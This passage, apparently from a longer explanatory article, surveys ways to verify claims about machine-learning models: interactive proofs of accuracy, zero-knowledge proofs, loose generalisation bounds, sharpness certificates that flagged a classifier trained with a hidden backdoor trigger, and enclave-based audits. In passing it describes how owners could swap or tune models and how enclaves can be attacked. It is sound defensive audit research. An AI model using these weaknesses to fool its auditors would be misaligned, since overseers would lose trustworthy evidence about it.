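4. The cooperative rejects the claim if the accuracy in the list is more than half a point from 95%.
5. Otherwise the cooperative picks some of the photographs at random, runs the model on them, and has its own expert label them. It rejects the claim if any result differs from the list.

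If the true accuracy is below 94%, the accuracy on the photographs is below 94.25%, but the list has to show at least 94.5% to pass. At least one entry in 400 must therefore be false. By the rule of three, 1,200 random rechecks have a 95% chance of finding a false entry.

A margin of a quarter of a point at 95% confidence requires about 295,000 photographs under Hoeffding's inequality. In general, the verifier needs on the order of 1/g² fresh inputs but only 1/g evaluations, or 10,000 and 100 in this example, ignoring constants. The protocol therefore saves the verifier labelling but not data collection. This helps when photographs are cheap and experts are expensive, but it would not help a hospital that can't find enough patients.

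Couteau and colleagues proved that a cleverer protocol can't avoid this. They compare a case where the claim is acceptable with one where it is just false enough to reject. In the second case, a dishonest owner can invent data and behave exactly as an honest owner would in the first. The verifier then can't tell the two cases apart from the owner's messages, so it has to rely on its own sample. Distinguishing two rates that differ by about g takes on the order of 1/g² draws. Claims close to 0% or 100% need fewer. By the rule of three, checking a claim of no errors takes only on the order of 1/g draws.

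The recheck in step 5 assumes that the two sides' experts always agree. For cases where they don't, Couteau and colleagues have the owner state the total score for the whole sample, then give a subtotal for each half before learning which half the verifier will choose. The two sides keep halving the chosen part in this way until one input is left, which the verifier's expert scores. The verifier repeats this many times and accepts if there are few enough mismatches.

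This protocol works only if g is more than twice the average disagreement between the experts. If they disagree about 3% of leaves, for example, g has to be more than six percentage points. The verifier also has to know an upper limit on this disagreement beforehand, because the protocol doesn't measure it. Sensible people often differ about judgements such as whether an answer is harmful, so for these, disagreement could be a more serious obstacle than the number of samples.

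If a public program produces each test input from a string of random numbers, the verifier has less work to do, because it can generate only the 1/g inputs it checks. A lottery draw held after the company has fixed its model could supply the random numbers for a public test set. The company would evaluate its model on the whole set once, and any number of auditors could then check its claims with about 1/g evaluations each.

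However, they would be checking the model's performance on generated inputs. If no event differs in probability by more than two percentage points between the generated and the real inputs, the model's overall accuracy can differ by at most two points. For a group that makes up 10% of the generated inputs, the paper's bound allows a difference of 50 points. The protocols don't establish how close the two distributions are, and finding out may take a large sample of real data.

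Couteau and colleagues also assume that the owner can't change the model during the audit. Otherwise, an owner who received the test inputs could train a new model on them and switch to it.

### Proving that a hidden model earned its score

A cryptographic commitment prevents the owner from switching models. The owner publishes a short string computed from the model's weights. The string reveals nothing useful about the weights, but the owner can't later produce different weights that match it.

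The owner can then use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that the owner knows a secret with a certain property, without revealing anything else about the secret. Here the secret is the model's weights, and the property is that they match the commitment and achieve a stated score when a public program runs the model on the test examples.

This proves that a particular hidden model earned a particular score on particular examples. Whether the score is evidence of performance on new data depends on how the examples were chosen. If the verifier draws them after the owner has published the commitment, the examples can't have influenced the model, and Hoeffding's margin applies as it would to any fresh sample. If the owner chooses them, the model may have been trained on them, and the proof will still be valid. Couteau and colleagues observe that most research on verifiable machine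 learning has focused on proving an evaluation's computations, and that an owner can still manipulate the result by choosing the data, metrics and settings.

These proofs are also slow. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), which uses secure hardware instead, describes one system for proving a model's outputs as orders of magnitude slower.

An owner can also prove in zero knowledge that a prescribed training procedure, applied to a committed dataset, produced the model's weights. That would make it harder to pass off a deliberately built spoof as the result of ordinary training. But Goldwasser and colleagues point out that proving a computation was done correctly does not show that its result is good. The training data may have been skewed, and a model can turn out badly even when its developer follows the procedure exactly. These proofs also take prohibitively long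 at present. Tan and colleagues estimate that a proof of training for VGG-11, an image classifier that is small by current standards, would take 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years.

### Why generalisation bounds are too loose

Ideally, an owner could use only a model's weights and training data to prove that it generalises, without testing it. This would require a generalisation bound, a proven upper limit on the generalisation gap.

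The simplest bound applies Hoeffding's inequality to every model in a class at once. With n training examples and |H| models, the gap is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

√( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

A network with p parameters of 32 bits each can take 2^(32p) different forms, so ln|H| is about 22p. With 50,000 training images, the network can have only about 11 parameters if the bound is to be five percentage points. For a network with ten million parameters, the formula gives a bound of about 4,700 percentage points, although the gap cannot exceed 100.

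The bound is this loose because it has to hold for every network of that size, including networks that memorise their training images and guess on everything else. Bounds that use the trained network's weights can be tighter, but according to Tan and colleagues, existing bounds for practical networks are often vacuous, meaning that they exclude nothing, or too loose to track the networks' actual performance. A proof that a model's accuracy is at least 20% does not help a buyer choose between models with 88% and 95% accuracy.

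### A certificate based on sharpness

Tan and colleagues propose certifying a measurement that tends to accompany good generalisation, though they do not claim that it guarantees good generalisation. The measurement is based on sharpness, which is how much a model's training loss rises when its weights change slightly. In many experiments, models whose loss rises little have done better on new data.

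Older measures of sharpness change the weights once and usually average the effect over the whole training set. They can miss a model that is very sensitive on some examples if the effects cancel out, or one that sits in a small flat region surrounded by steep ones. Tan and colleagues therefore make several changes in a row and call the result directional sharpness:

1. Use a public random seed to pick a small batch of training examples, such as eight.
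2. Calculate how steeply the loss on that batch changes with the weights, which gives its sharpness.
3. Adjust the weights by one step of SAM, a training method that looks for flat regions.
4. Repeat with new batches, for five steps in the cheapest version.
5. Divide the square of each sharpness value by the loss on its batch, take logarithms, and compute their standard deviation. A low result means that the model remained stable.

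Across a grid of 1,152 image classifiers, directional sharpness had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the gap between training and test loss, compared with 0.58 for the best older measure. Given a random pair of models, it picked the one with the smaller gap about 86% of the time, and the older measure did so about 79% of the time.

Directional sharpness exposed faulty training better than the older measure did. In one experiment, Tan and colleagues trained a classifier on images of which 1% contained a hidden trigger, so that it misbehaved whenever the trigger appeared. The classifier was as accurate on ordinary test images as a clean model, but its directional sharpness was about 16 times as high. Its score on the older measure was only 1.7 times as high. When 10% of the training labels were wrong, the ratios were 5.6 for directional sharpness and 1.01 for the older measure.

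These comparisons are between individual pairs of small models, so they don't show how often the method would raise a false alarm. The measure seems to detect that something unusual happened in training, which may or may not cause trouble in use. The comparisons don't test generalisation in the textbook sense, because the model with wrong training labels did as well as the clean one on the standard test set, which is the usual evidence of how a model performs on new data from the same source.

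The owner can turn the measurement into a certificate by proving in zero knowledge that the model's directional sharpness on a committed training set is below some threshold. Tan and colleagues estimate that this proof would take 89 minutes for VGG-11. It would be about 80,000 times faster than proving the training because it covers only five steps on eight examples each, while the training run has hundreds of thousands of steps. They extrapolated both times from the published costs of an earlier proof system and didn't run either proof.

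The verifier still has to trust that the training set is authentic, because an owner who could invent one might choose examples on which the model looks stable. Tan and colleagues leave this to trusted data sources or further proofs. The verifier also has to calibrate a threshold on models of known quality for the same kind of task, because there is no universal one. Most importantly, the proof establishes only the value of the measurement, and the link between that value and generalisation rests on experiments alone. If the cryptographic assumptions behind spoofing hold, no quickly computed measure can work for every deliberately built model.

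In the certification experiments, the verifier has the model, and only the training data is hidden. The verifier could also test the model on fresh examples, which would give more direct evidence of its accuracy. The certificate is most useful when fresh labelled examples are hard to get, or when the verifier suspects a fault that an ordinary test wouldn't trigger.

### Running the audit on secure hardware

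Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which encrypts the program's memory and keeps the rest of the computer from reading or altering it. The hardware also holds a secret key. With this key it signs an attestation, a statement of exactly which software the enclave has loaded. Schnabl and colleagues use enclaves to audit a model that the auditor never sees:

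1. An enclave starts from publicly available software and issues an attestation with a fresh encryption key.
2. The developer checks the attestation and sends the model in encrypted form. The auditor does the same with the test questions and the scoring code.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall result. A new attestation binds the result to hash values of the model, the questions and the scoring code, and goes into a public log.
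4. When people later use the model, it runs in another enclave, which first checks that the model's hash value matches the audited one. Each user can receive an attestation that links the question, the answer, the model and the audit result.

The protocol keeps tests secret even when the model is closed. It also lets customers check that they are using the model that earned the published score. Because the auditor takes part in every run, a developer could not try 27 variants without the auditor knowing and report only the best.

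The prototype was slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues ran the eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 in an Amazon enclave that had no graphics processor. The model produced about two tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12. They expect an enclave with a suitable graphics processor to reduce the extra cost to as little as five times that of ordinary use, but they didn't build one.

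Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress the model to fit the enclave's limited memory, which lowered its score on a standard knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%. The protocol can prove that one model is a compressed version of another, and they treat an audit of the compressed version as a valid approximation of an audit of the original. That approximation calls for caution, because a difference of 7.5 percentage points could easily change a buyer's decision.

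Everyone involved must trust the hardware's manufacturer, which in the prototype was Amazon. Researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves, including reading secrets from side effects of the computation and tampering with memory. An attestation records the software and firmware versions, so users can refuse versions with known faults, but undiscovered faults remain a risk. Running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware would make the result harder to fake but a leak more likely, because one broken enclave could expose the model and the questions.

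An enclave will also attest to the result of a bad test. The hash values will still match if the scoring code rejects correct answers or the questions have already leaked.

### Which premises each method secures

The table compares the methods on the first four premises behind a validation score. To the extent that a method secures one of these premises, it also secures the fifth, because the verifier no longer has to take the owner's word for it.

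| Method | Is the test fresh? | Does it match deployment? | Is it the same system? | Are there enough examples? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC verification | Yes, the client draws its own examples | Only if the client draws them from deployment | Yes, the client receives the model | Sometimes needs fewer than learning does |
| Interactive proof of an average | Yes, if the verifier collects inputs after the owner fixes the model | Only if the inputs come from deployment | Assumes that the owner doesn't switch models | Saves labelling, but not fresh inputs |
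| Zero-knowledge proof of a score | Yes, if the verifier picks examples after the commitment | Only if the examples come from deployment | Proves which weights earned the score | No saving, and each example costs more |
| Sharpness certificate | Uses no test examples | No | Covers one model and one training set | Doesn't measure how often the model fails |
| Attestable audit | Keeps the questions from the developer | Only if the auditor's questions do | Yes, if customers also use an enclave | No saving, and each example costs more |

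Establishing the second premise requires collecting inputs from the place where the model will be used. The cooperative could ask the wheat company to publish a commitment to its model in August, photograph leaves in growers' fields in September, and then have the company prove its score on those photographs. The cooperative would learn how accurate the model was that month without seeing the weights, and would know that the company had not tuned the model to the photographs. But a proof about the weights doesn't cover the phone app. If the app shrinks each photograph before passing it to the model, growers could get worse answers than the proved score suggests.
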